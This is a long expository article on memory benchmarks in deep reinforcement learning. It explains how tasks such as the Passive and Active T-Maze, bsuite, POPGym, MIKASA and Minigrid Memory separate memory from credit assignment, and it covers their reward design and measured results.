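# Benchmarks for memory in deep reinforcement learning: what Ballet, POPGym, Minigrid Memory and similar environments each test

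## What a memory benchmark is and how a memory task is built

A memory benchmark in deep reinforcement learning is a set of simulated tasks in which a learning program can do well only by using information it no longer observes. Most of the tasks are small games. In Minigrid Memory, the program observes an object, moves down a corridor and must pick the exit marked by the same object. In Ballet, it watches up to eight dances, one after another, and must then find the dancer who performed a particular dance. Researchers use such games to compare neural network designs, and the comparison is meaningful only if success depends on memory and little else.

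*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) divides memory into choosing what to encode, retaining it long enough, and updating or discarding it once it is out of date. According to the paper, most existing benchmarks reward only retention. A program can be good at one of these abilities and bad at another, so it matters which one a game tests.

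### Agents, observations and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment, here a simulated game that advances in steps. At each step the agent receives an observation (an image, or a few numbers describing what is nearby) and picks an action, such as "move forward". The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, a number that is high when the agent does well. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and new episodes often have a new random layout.

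An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network so that the agent collects more reward over the episode. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how much each update changes the policy.

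Later rewards normally count for less. The quantity the agent maximizes, the return, is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$: a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. That is harmless in a short game. At 500 steps, though, the same reward is worth less than 0.01, so a long memory task with an ordinary discount factor can leave the agent with almost no reason to get the answer right.

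"Memory" can refer to two things in deep reinforcement learning. Training changes the network's weights, giving the agent skills that last across episodes, much as a person remembers how to ride a bicycle. The agent may also need to remember a particular fact within an episode, such as which object it saw at the start, that is useless once the episode ends. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) uses terms from psychology, calling the skill procedural memory and the fact declarative memory. The benchmarks described here test declarative memory.

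### Why most standard tasks need little memory

Most of the tasks that made deep reinforcement learning well known don't test memory. The best-known collection is a set of old Atari video games. A single screen of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction or speed, so the standard Atari agent receives the last four screens together and can work out from them how the ball is moving. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, examined the 49 commonly used games and could not identify any that hid relevant information from an agent given four screens. To test memory, they had to create Flickering Pong, a version of the game in which each screen goes blank with probability one half.

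Researchers similarly often make simulated robot control tasks harder by hiding the velocities of the robot's joints, but an agent can recover a velocity from two successive positions. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) concludes that Atari and MuJoCo, the usual robot simulator, need only minimal memory. A good score on either is therefore very weak evidence that an agent can remember something for a hundred steps.

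### Partially observable tasks and the two-exit maze

A task is partially observable when the current observation does not contain everything needed to choose the best action. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, put the condition in terms of prediction. Write $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $h_t$ for everything the agent has observed and done up to and including that step, and $x_t$ for what the environment returns in response, namely the reward and the next observation. Then under partial observability

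$$P(x_t \mid h_t) \neq P(x_t \mid o_t, a_t),$$

which means that knowing the earlier history changes what one should expect next.

An agent usually needs memory because some places look alike. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) describes an agent going from an office to a printer that may be in either of two stretches of hallway that look the same but require different moves. If the agent has no memory and always makes the same move when it sees the same view, it gets stuck forever in one of the two hallways, and the average number of steps to the printer is infinite.

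A maze with two exits gives a cleaner case, because one can calculate exactly what memory is worth. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign indicates whether the goal lies to the left or the right of the junction at the far end. The sign is visible only at the start, and each side is equally likely. Now take an agent that acts on the current observation alone. The junction looks the same in every episode, so the agent turns left there with some fixed probability $p$. When the goal is on the left it succeeds with probability $p$, and when the goal is on the right it succeeds with probability $1-p$. Overall that makes

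$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $p$ is. In the version that Ni and colleagues built, an agent that remembers the sign can earn a return of 1.0, and the best memoryless agent earns 0.5.

The calculation assumes that the observation at the junction doesn't reveal the correct turn. If the corridor were wide and the observation included the agent's position, a memoryless agent could learn to follow the left wall after one sign and the right wall after the other, then use its position at the junction to choose the turn. The one-half limit therefore depends on the maze, and a designer has to check that it holds.

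### How agents remember

The simplest design is a network that maps only the current observation to an action, so it has no memory. Researchers train one as a memoryless baseline to find what score an agent can reach without memory.

The next step up is to stack frames, as the Atari agents do, feeding the network the last $k$ observations at once. This works well when the missing information is recent, but the agent cannot see the sign in the maze if it appeared more than $k$ steps ago. Increasing $k$ quickly increases the computation required. Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023), who introduced *POPGym*, a collection of fifteen small memory tasks, note that the approach does not scale to longer spans.

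A recurrent network carries an internal state of fixed size instead of storing the history. At each step, it computes a new state from the old one and the latest observation and action: $m_t = \mu(o_t, a_t, m_{t-1})$. The formula doesn't limit how long information can survive, but training does. For the network to learn that the sign at step 1 mattered at step 100, the error at step 100 has to pass back through every step in between, and in simple recurrent networks it tends to either vanish or explode.

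Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent network designed to address this problem. Its memory cells let the error pass back without shrinking, and each cell has three learned gates. The input gate controls what enters the cell, the output gate controls when the contents affect the rest of the network, and the forget gate clears the cell when the contents are no longer useful. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a related, simpler design that has fewer parameters and performs similarly in many applications.

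A transformer instead keeps a window of past steps and, at each decision, computes how much weight to give each one, an operation called attention. A sign from 500 steps ago is as accessible as one from 5 steps ago, provided both are inside the window. In the traditional design, the computer memory needed grows with the square of the window's length. Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Gym*, a set of visual memory games, use a variant called Transformer-XL with a window that slides along as the episode proceeds.

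The same task can test different kinds of memory in different agents. Cherepanov and colleagues count a task as short-term memory if the needed event still lies within the steps an agent can process at once, and as long-term memory if it lies further back. A 100-step corridor is a short-term problem for a transformer with a 200-step window but a long-term problem for one with a 50-step window. Experimenters therefore need to report the window as well as the corridor length to show which kind of memory they tested.

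It is easy to pick a task on which these designs perform about equally well. Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of the standard Atari network with an LSTM and gave it one screen at a time instead of four. The two agents scored about the same on average across nine ordinary games, as one would expect if four screens already contain everything the agent needs. When they made the screens flicker for agents trained on the ordinary games, both agents lost points, but the LSTM agent kept more of its score.

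### The parts of a memory task

Suppose someone reads a friend a shopping list of milk, eggs, bread and lemons. The phone rings, and the friend spends five minutes talking about something else before having to recite the list. This example contains nearly everything that varies between memory benchmarks.

A cue is information the agent receives now and will need later. It can take a single step, like a sign in a maze, or many steps, like a dance, which the agent has to piece together before it can remember it. Some tasks flag the cue with an explicit marker. In tasks without one, the agent must also learn what to store and what to ignore.

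Memory tasks also differ in how much the agent must remember. The sign in the maze carries one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Four different items from a shop that stocks fifty come to about 18 bits if any order will do, and about 22 if the friend must recite them in the order given. Order also changes the kind of storage that works, because ticks on a list of the fifty products would record the items but not their order. If the speaker calls out "no lemons, get limes", the friend has to replace one item and keep the other three. Shchendrigin and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a pedestrian who has read "turn left at the park" then comes to a detour sign. The new instruction replaces the old one entirely, so remembering the first sign perfectly is not enough to go the right way.

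The delay is the number of steps between the cue and the decision that depends on it. The phone call is a distractor, an event during the delay that has no bearing on the answer. A delay with distractors is harder than an empty one of the same length, because during training the agent has to discover which of its many observations was connected with the reward at the end. Some distractors also give rewards. In one task that Ni and colleagues used, the agent collects apples during the delay, each worth a reward, so the longer the delay, the smaller the share of the total reward that depends on memory.

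A decision point is a moment when the agent must act on what it remembers. A maze has one, while reciting a four-item list has four in a row. If the game ends at the first mistake, an agent that gets each item right 90% of the time completes the list only about 66% of the time.

The last two parts of a memory task are the observation and the score. The observation may be a vector, which is a short list of numbers or symbols, or an image, from which the agent must first learn to extract what matters. An agent that fails with images may have forgotten the cue or may never have recognised it. The score may count only complete successes, give credit for partial ones, or add up the total reward. A friend who comes back with three items out of four gets 0% if only complete successes count and 75% with partial credit. Pleines and colleagues instead build endless tasks modelled on the car game "I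 packed my bag", in which each player repeats the list so far and adds an item. The task gets harder within the episode until the agent fails, and the score is how far it got.

### Where the T-shaped maze comes from

The two-exit maze is much older than reinforcement learning. *Rodent maze studies* (Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij, 2024) credits Willard Small with building the first maze for rats at the start of the twentieth century, modelled on the hedge maze at Hampton Court. Robert Yerkes used a T-shaped maze for earthworms in the early 1910s, Walter Hunter soon put rats in a T-shaped box, and Edward Tolman took up the design in the 1920s. Hunter's rats could learn to alternate left, right, left, right, but none mastered left, left, right, right in the same box.

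Tolman also noticed that rats alternate without any training, apparently because they prefer the arm they have explored less recently. An animal must remember where it went last time to alternate, and the habit became a standard memory test. *Apparatus design and behavioural testing protocol* (d'Isa, Comi and Leocani, 2021) reports that healthy animals alternate on about 70–75% of trials, against a chance level of 50%, and that the rate falls as the pause between trials gets longer. A deficit may show only after a longer pause. In one experiment the paper cites, stressed animals alternated normally after 30 or 60 seconds and did worse only after 90.

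Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), turned the maze into a test for artificial agents. The agent had to remember a "road sign" at the start rather than its own last choice. Bakker wanted to know how long a gap an LSTM could bridge without making the task difficult in any other way, so each observation was just three digits: 011 or 110 for the sign, 101 everywhere in the corridor and 010 at the junction. The reward was 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong turn or standing still.

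Bakker varied the corridor from 5 to 70 steps, with ten training runs at each length. The LSTM agent succeeded in every run up to 50 steps and got gradually worse in longer corridors. An older type of recurrent network began to fail at much shorter lengths. A table-based agent with a single memory bit that it could switch on and off did worst, even though the task requires only one bit, to store the sign. Bakker's explanation is that this agent could not learn to use the bit because it had no way to compute how its past steps affected its later performance.

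## Measuring how much memory a task demands

An agent can fail in a long corridor in two ways, as the failure of Bakker's table-based agent suggests. It may forget the sign before it reaches the junction, which is a failure of memory, or it may never learn which early action earned a late reward, which is a failure of credit assignment. Ni and colleagues measured each difficulty separately, as a number of steps that researchers can often estimate from the task's rules before training an agent.

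### Memory length

The full history $h_{1:t}$ contains everything the agent has observed up to step $t$ and its actions before that step. The recent history $h_{t-n+1:t}$ contains only the last $n$ observations and the actions between them. Ni and colleagues define four memory lengths, each the smallest $n$ for which the recent history does as well as the full history.

The reward memory length, $m_{\text{reward}}$, is the smallest $n$ that always gives the same expected reward as the full history:

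$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_{t-n+1:t}, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_{1:t}, a_t].$$

The transition memory length, $m_{\text{transit}}$, is the smallest $n$ that always gives the same forecast of the next observation:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid h_{1:t}, a_t) = P(o_{t+1} \mid h_{t-n+1:t}, a_t).$$

Two properties of a task measure how much memory it demands. One is how far back the reward depends on the past, and the other is how far back the next observation does. In a two-exit maze that lasts $T$ steps and has a featureless corridor, both equal $T$. The last reward depends on the sign, which the agent saw at step 1. The next observation depends on the whole past because every corridor square looks alike, so the agent can tell whether the junction comes next only by counting all its moves so far.

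The other two lengths depend on the agent's policy $\pi$. The policy memory length, $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi)$, is the smallest $n$ for which the agent's choice depends only on the last $n$ observations and the actions between them:

$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{1:t}) = \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-n+1:t}).$$

An agent that receives 500 past steps but uses only the last three has a policy memory length of 3. The value memory length, $l_{\text{value}}(\pi)$, is the smallest $n$ for which the last $n$ steps give the same expected total reward as the full history. This expected total, $Q^\pi(h_{1:t}, a_t)$, assumes the agent takes action $a_t$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards.

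A benchmark designer mostly wants to know how far back an agent must remember in order to play perfectly. That is hard to compute directly, because one would first have to find the perfect policy. Ni and colleagues prove a ceiling that depends on the task alone. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy with the shortest possible policy memory length. Then

$$l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) \le l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}).$$

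To see why the left inequality holds, suppose that the last five observations were enough to compute the value of every action, but $\pi^*$ used the last eight. A policy that picks the action with the highest value would need only five observations and would do at least as well as $\pi^*$. This contradicts the assumption that $\pi^*$ has the shortest memory of any optimal policy.

For the right inequality, write out the expected total reward step by step. Each future step involves a reward, an observation and an action that the policy will choose. Forecasting the rewards and observations takes at most $m_{\text{reward}}$ and $m_{\text{transit}}$ steps of history. The policy's next action depends on $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*)$ observations, but one of those hasn't happened yet, so only $l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) - 1$ of them lie in the history the agent already has. Therefore

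$$l_{\text{value}}(\pi^*) \le \max(m_{\text{reward}}, m_{\text{transit}}, l_{\text{mem}}(\pi^*) - 1).$$

The last term can't be the largest, because then $l_{\text{value}}$ would be smaller than $l_{\text{mem}}$, which contradicts the left inequality. Dropping that term gives the theorem.

When the current observation contains everything relevant, the reward and transition lengths are both at most 1, and the theorem gives the familiar result that an agent can act optimally without memory. In other tasks, the theorem's upper bound can be much higher than the memory an agent needs. In POPGym's Repeat First, the reward depends on the first observation however long the episode lasts, so the bound is the length of the whole episode, but an agent can play perfectly with a memory of two steps.

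### Credit assignment length

Let $G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a)$ be the expected reward over the next $n$ steps if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The credit assignment length is the smallest $n$ at which a best action $a^*$ has pulled ahead of every action $a'$ that is not among the best:

$$c(h_{1:t}; \pi) = \min\{\, n : G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a^*) > G_n^\pi(h_{1:t}, a') \ \text{for all such } a' \,\}.$$

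That is the length for one situation. The length for a policy is the longest among the situations it meets, and the length for a task is the shortest that any optimal policy achieves. If every mistake immediately reduces the reward, the length is 1. If the agent's first action determines a reward that arrives only at step $T$, the length is $T$.

Key-to-Door is a small visual game with a long credit assignment length. The agent can pick up a key in the first phase, then collects apples for immediate rewards, and finally reaches a door, where its reward depends on whether it has the key. Playing well takes little memory, since there is only one door and the agent should always go to it. The hard part is learning that the reward at the door depends on picking up the key much earlier.

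Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, tested the effect of delaying rewards alone. (A POMDP is the formal model of a partially observable task.) At each of 256 steps, the agent receives a random number between 0 and 1 and must name which of eight intervals contains it. Delaying every reward by a fixed number of steps raises the reward memory length, but the best answer still depends only on the current number. Agents did worse as the delay grew, and those with memory networks did no better than a memoryless one. When the researchers delayed rewards in a pole-balancing task, however, performance no longer declined steadily, so a long delay doesn't always make learning harder.

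*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, or bsuite (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), had already introduced separate tests for the two difficulties. Its Memory Length task keeps only the sign and the final choice from the two-exit maze. The agent observes $+1$ or $-1$ at the first step, then zeros along with a clock, and must repeat the original value at the last step. Episodes last from 1 to 100 steps. The agent's actions before the last step change nothing, so the credit assignment length is 1. Umbrella Length tests credit assignment without requiring memory. Only the first decision matters, and its consequence stays observable, but the reward for it comes at the end of the episode, after a string of random rewards unrelated to that decision.

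On Memory Length, an agent with a recurrent network did well up to 30 steps, but beyond that its performance fell abruptly to chance. The cutoff arose because Osband and colleagues had trained the agent by passing errors back through 30 steps. The result therefore measures how far back the training reached, and the same network might remember for longer if its training covered more steps.

### The Passive and Active T-Maze

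In bsuite's Memory Length, the agent cannot influence what it observes, so it faces an ordinary supervised learning problem. For that reason, Ni and colleagues instead built two mazes in which the agent has to move left, right, up or down. A long corridor leads to a junction with one possible goal above it and another below, and the agent can observe which goal is real only at a square called the oracle.

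In the Passive T-Maze the agent starts on the oracle, so it receives the cue without doing anything. The corridor is $T-1$ steps long. Let $x_{t+1}$ be the agent's distance from the oracle after its move at step $t$. The reward for each of the first $T-1$ steps is

$$R_t = \frac{\mathbf{1}(x_{t+1} \ge t) - 1}{T-1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. An agent that is on schedule gets 0, and one that has fallen behind loses $1/(T-1)$. At step $T$ it gets 1 if it reaches the correct goal. An agent that never leaves the start ends with −1, well below the 0.5 for guessing at the junction.

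The agent receives an immediate penalty for any wrong move in the corridor, and if it turns the wrong way at the junction, it loses the final reward on that same step. The credit assignment length is therefore 1, while the memory length is $T$.

In the Active T-Maze, the oracle lies one step to the left of the start. The agent must step away from the junction to look at the cue, then turn round and walk to the junction, which is $T-2$ steps from the oracle. The first move is free, and the schedule allows for the detour. Now compare stepping left with heading straight for the junction. Neither choice incurs a penalty on the way, so both have earned exactly 0 after any number of steps below $T$. They separate only at the end, when the agent that looked at the cue can choose correctly and the other has to guess:

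$$G_n(\text{left}) = G_n(\text{right}) = 0 \ \text{ for } n < T, \qquad G_T(\text{left}) = 1, \quad G_T(\text{right}) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Moving the oracle by one square has raised the credit assignment length from 1 to $T$ without changing the memory length.

An agent that makes one wrong move in the passive corridor can never get back on schedule. If an agent made a wrong move on one step in a hundred, it would complete 1,500 steps without error about once in 3.5 million episodes. Ni and colleagues therefore reduced the rate of random exploration to $1/T$ during training, which keeps the chance of an episode with no random action near 37% however long the corridor is.

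### What the two mazes showed in 2023

Ni and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer with the same internal width on both mazes, using ten random seeds for each setting. They gave both networks the full episode as context. In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer succeeded at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where its return fell below the 0.5 that a memoryless agent can get.

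That score suggests the LSTM had problems besides forgetting the cue. To do worse than guessing, it must also have made mistakes in the corridor or failed to reach the junction on time. The transformer succeeded, but its window covered the whole episode, so even the 1,500-step corridor tested only its short-term memory, as defined earlier.

In the Active T-Maze, both networks failed at 250 steps. Ni and colleagues attributed the failure to credit assignment, because the transformer had already shown it could remember for that long and its positive returns meant it could reach the junction. They found the same pattern in Key-to-Door, where both networks struggled at 250 steps. At about 100 steps, the transformer did better than the LSTM on both tasks. A second layer helped the transformer at these medium lengths, but four layers were no better than two, and neither version succeeded on the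 long tasks.

Some of the difficulty may have come from the training settings. The maze is defined without discounting, but the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99. With that discount, the half-point advantage of stepping left at the start is worth $0.5 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 0.18$ in a 100-step maze and only about 0.04 in a 250-step maze. The agents also trained for 4,000 episodes in the active maze and 8,000 in the passive one. These agents failed at long credit assignment, but the experiment does not show that transformers necessarily fail at it.

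### Longer corridors since 2023

Memory results have since passed 1,500 steps. *Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a 2,000-step T-shaped maze whose corridor allows only forward moves. Its network, also called Memo, is a transformer that periodically compresses its recent past into a few summaries and keeps all of them. It reached the full reward, as did a transformer with access to the complete history. A recurrent version, which carries forward a fixed number of summaries and keeps rewriting them, took ten times as long to first reach the full reward and never held it for three checkpoints in a row.

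Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, reached 100% success in corridors of up to a million steps. Each layer of their transformer has a small set of memory slots outside its attention window. The network writes new information into empty slots first and, once they are full, blends it into the least recently updated slot. However, they trained the network to imitate demonstrations, so it never had to discover by trial and error which actions earned reward. The result is strong evidence that the network can retain information over a very long delay, but it doesn't address the active maze's problem. Memo's result doesn't either, because the agent can only move forward in its corridor and so can't make a wrong move before the junction.

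A very short maze can also reveal a lack of memory if the network's context window is even shorter. *Decision Titan* (2026) tests networks with a five-step context window in a maze where the agent must use a cue from six steps earlier. The standard Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded episodes, fails, but a version with an added long-term memory solves the maze.

The 2023 mazes are still in use. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) tests agents on both at several lengths. *MATE* (2026) replaces the schedule with a penalty based on the agent's velocity, so the learning signal no longer depends on the time step. In its active maze, the agent also receives a false cue at the start and cannot move toward the junction on the first step. The agent has to learn which of two cues to trust as well as where to find the real one.

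### What existing tasks demand

Ni and colleagues estimated the lengths by hand for about thirty tasks, including their own. Calculating them exactly is usually infeasible, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In the selection below, $T$ is the length of the whole episode.

| Task | Longest episode (steps) | Memory needed by the best policy | Ceiling from the theorem | Credit assignment length |
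|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory Length (bsuite) | 100 | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| TMaze Long, with or without noise | 100 | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | $T$ | $T$ | 1 |
| Repeat First (POPGym) | 831 | 2 | $T$ | 1 |
| Ballet | 1,024 | at least 464 | $T$ | short |
| Mortar Mayhem (Memory Gym) | 135 | long | long | at most 25 |
| Minigrid Memory, 17 × 17 | 1,445 | at most 51 | $T$ | at most 51 |
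| Memory Maze, 15 × 15 | 4,000 | long | long | at most 225 |
| Bakker's maze | 70 | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | $T$ | $T$ |
| Umbrella Length (bsuite) | 100 | 1 | 1 | $T$ |

Episode length is a poor measure of how much memory a task demands. The largest Minigrid Memory maze allows 1,445 steps, but a good agent needs at most 51, enough to cross the maze three times. Solving the maze therefore doesn't show that a network can remember anything for a thousand steps.

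Bakker's maze has no penalty for moving backwards along the corridor, so Ni and colleagues put its credit assignment length close to the length of the full episode. The LSTM did worse in corridors longer than 50 steps. It may have forgotten the sign or failed to learn to walk to the junction, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What the lengths leave out

A memory length measures how far back the relevant information lies, but not how much of it there is. bsuite's Memory Bits task varies the amount from 1 to 100 bits, with the episode length fixed at 2. Its companion task, Memory Length, tests long delays but with only a small amount of information, so neither task tests whether an agent can remember a large amount over a long delay.

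*Streaming Recurrent Memory* (2026) varies how much an agent must remember in a maze. The agent first observes two, four or eight symbols, each paired with "left" or "right". After a ten-step delay, one of the symbols reappears at the junction and the agent must turn in the direction paired with it. The paper's network succeeds about 99.7% of the time in all three versions, so eight pairs are evidently too few to test its limits at this delay. Because each pair takes time to present, the episode also grows from 15 steps with two pairs to 27 with eight, so the amount to remember and the episode length don't vary independently.

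*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) introduced MIKASA, a suite of memory tasks that includes 32 for a simulated robot arm. In RememberColor, the robot observes a coloured cube for five steps and an empty table for five more. Then three, five or nine cubes appear, and it must touch the one with the original colour. The delay is the same in every version. With frequent rewards for progress, an LSTM agent succeeded every time with three colours, while a memoryless agent succeeded 25% of the time. With five or nine colours, both agents' success rates fell to nearly zero.

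The LSTM's drop in success between three colours and five probably reflects trouble with learning from the images or controlling the arm, as well as any trouble with remembering. Remembering one of five colours takes less than one bit more than remembering one of three, and an agent that forgot the colour and touched one of the five cubes at random would still be right 20% of the time. An agent that scores near zero isn't reliably touching the cubes at all. A memoryless agent that received the complete state of the simulation as numbers solved every version, so the tasks are possible. However, this control removes the difficulty of interpreting images along with the need for memory.

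The lengths also don't account for noise. One version of TMaze Long adds random noise to the observations, which can make the cue harder to pick out and preserve, but both versions have the same entries in the table. Similarly, credit assignment length doesn't reflect how much intermediate rewards fluctuate. In Key-to-Door, varying rewards from apples can hide the effect of the key.

These measures also don't capture the need to update memory. Suppose an agent walks through a hundred corridors, each with a new sign that replaces the last. The correct turn depends only on the latest sign, so the distance back to the relevant cue is one corridor, however many old signs the agent has to discard. In such a task, called Endless T-Maze, Shchendrigin and colleagues found that an LSTM agent succeeded in most settings while a transformer often failed, the opposite of the ranking in the Passive T-Maze.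 They suspect that the transformer trains unstably when rewards are rare, so updating may not fully explain the reversal.

Wang and colleagues propose describing a task's memory demand by the set of past moments an agent needs to predict the next observation and reward, rather than by a single length. They calculate how much information each moment contributes and write the result as a polynomial, in which each term's exponent is the distance into the past and its coefficient is the information in bits.

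Take the final reward in a two-exit maze, for an agent that turns left or right at random. Before the turn, the reward is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. Knowing the sign alone doesn't help to predict it, and neither does knowing the turn alone, but together they settle it. The method splits the credit equally, and if the sign appeared $k$ steps ago the result is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}x^k.$$

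Making the corridor longer raises the polynomial's exponent, and adding more possible signs and exits changes its coefficients. The polynomial therefore separates how long an agent must remember information from how much it must remember, which a memory length cannot do. Wang and colleagues say that the method needs so much computation that it is mostly limited to small artificial tasks.

### Sorting tasks by what the agent must remember

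The MIKASA paper instead sorts tasks by the kind of information to be remembered, drawing on psychology. Object memory is memory for things and their properties, such as which fruit a robot put in the fridge. Spatial memory is memory for places and layouts, such as where a mug stood before the robot moved it to clean. Sequential memory is memory for order, such as the order in which ingredients went into a soup. Memory capacity is the ability to hold several items at once. A task can belong to more than one category.

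Cherepanov and colleagues class Minigrid Memory as object memory, which fits easily because the agent observes an object and later looks for its match. They put the Passive T-Maze in the same category, although they describe the agent as memorising the goal's location, which sounds like spatial memory. The choice hardly matters for the network, which has to store one bit either way. The categories omit a bigger difference between the two tasks, which is that the agent must go and look at the cue in Minigrid Memory but receives it without having to look for it in the Passive T-Maze.

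Ballet gets two labels, sequential and object. Both are reasonable, since the agent has to follow the order of the steps to recognise a dance and then remember which dancer performed it. But an agent could fail at either one, and the score wouldn't distinguish between the two failures.

The hardest colour task for the robot arm has two versions, which differ in how much the agent must remember as well as in the category of memory they test. The robot observes seven coloured cubes one after another, and must then pick them out from nine. The paper classes the task as memory capacity if any order will do, and as sequential memory if the robot must repeat the original order. There are only 36 ways to choose seven colours from nine, or about 5 bits, and an agent could succeed by remembering the two colours that never appeared. With order included, there are 181,440 possibilities, or about 17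 bits. An agent that passed the unordered version and failed the ordered one might have trouble with order, or it might lack the capacity to store the extra information. The five agents that Cherepanov and colleagues trained on 1,000 recorded successes per task, with reward only for completing it, scored zero on both versions.

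## One cue carried down a corridor, and cues that replace one another

Minigrid Memory requires an agent to remember a single bit, compared with about 17 for the robot that must repeat seven colours in order. A middling score can still have several causes, because the agent may have to find the cue before it can remember it, and the default reward also depends on how fast the agent walks.

### The room, the hallway and the fork

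The non-profit Farama Foundation maintains Minigrid, a library of small worlds made of square tiles. According to *Memory*, the foundation's official description of the task, the agent starts in a small room where it sees an object. A narrow hallway leads to a fork with an object at each end. The agent must go to the one that matches the object in the room.

The agent observes a 7 × 7 block of tiles instead of the whole map. Three numbers describe each tile by giving the type of object on it, the object's colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. The agent also receives the direction it is facing and a written instruction that is the same in every episode. It can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object or toggle one. Two further actions have no use in this task. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time.

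Suppose the object in the room is a key. The agent sees it and walks down the hallway, where nothing indicates the answer. At the fork it finds a key on one side and a ball on the other. A memoryless agent can see both objects but can't tell which one matches, so it succeeds half the time. The cue in the two-exit maze indicates a direction, whereas here the agent has to remember an object and recognise it. One bit of memory is still enough, because there are only two possible objects.

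### A reward that mixes speed with memory

An agent that reaches the correct object after $t$ steps earns

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $T$ is the step limit. The wrong object earns 0, and so does running out of time. The limit is five times the square of the maze's width, which comes to 845 steps for the 13 × 13 maze and 1,445 for the 17 × 17 one.

In the 13 × 13 maze, the average reward alone can't distinguish an agent that has a memory from one that doesn't. An agent that goes straight to the fork and guesses, finishing in 15 steps, earns 0.49 on average. An agent with a perfect memory that wanders, taking 475 steps to reach the correct object, also earns 0.49.

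The formula still gives the agent a good reason to look at the cue, because a 20-step detour lowers the reward by only about 0.02, while knowing the answer doubles the chance of success. So the problem is mainly one of measurement. In August 2026, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen fixed this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* by replacing the formula with a flat reward of 1 for the correct object and 0 otherwise. They also reported the success rate, computed from the agent's position rather than its reward. Speed still mattered a little during training, because their discount factor of 0.999 makes a reward at step 845 worth 43% of an immediate one, but it no longer affected the reported score.

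### Does the agent have to look for the cue?

The Farama Foundation's description suggests that the agent can see the cue from the start. Malegaonkar and colleagues instead describe an agent that starts near the cue but still has to observe it. They consider this trivial with the default 7 × 7 view but a real search with a 3 × 3 view.

To test how much the search matters, they trained six networks on the 13 × 13 maze with and without an exploration bonus, a small extra reward for observations that are new within the episode. Three of the networks (RetNet, GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2) are newer designs that, like the LSTM and GRU, carry a state from step to step. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs and covers one of the two bonuses they tried.

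| Network | 3 × 3 view, no bonus | 3 × 3 view, bonus | 7 × 7 view, no bonus | 7 × 7 view, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| RetNet | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Memoryless | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With the small view and no bonus, the LSTM succeeded half the time. It must have reached an object in nearly every episode, or its score would have been lower, so it had learned to walk to the fork but wasn't using the cue. The same network reached 0.98 with the bonus, so it could hold one bit for the length of the hallway. The bonus didn't reveal the answer, because the memoryless agent still scored 0.50 with it, no better than guessing. A score of one half in this maze is therefore weak evidence that a network forgets, since it may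 never have learned to go and look at the cue.

The default view seems to leave some of this difficulty in place, because a reward for looking around helped more than it should have if the cue were plainly visible at the first step of every episode. That reward may also have made training easier in other ways. Malegaonkar and colleagues found that training runs tended to end up either at one half or close to 1, which means few agents scored near the average of 0.76.

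They also tried penalizing the agent $1/845$ for every action except one that does nothing. With the small view and no bonus for new observations, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet still scored 0.49 or 0.50. The penalty didn't change whether these networks learned the task, whereas the bonus did.

### Why 51 steps of memory are enough

The agent can turn round and go back to look at the cue again, and an episode ends only when the agent reaches an object or runs out of time. The agent therefore partly controls the delay, unlike in the Passive T-Maze, where one wrong move puts it permanently behind schedule.

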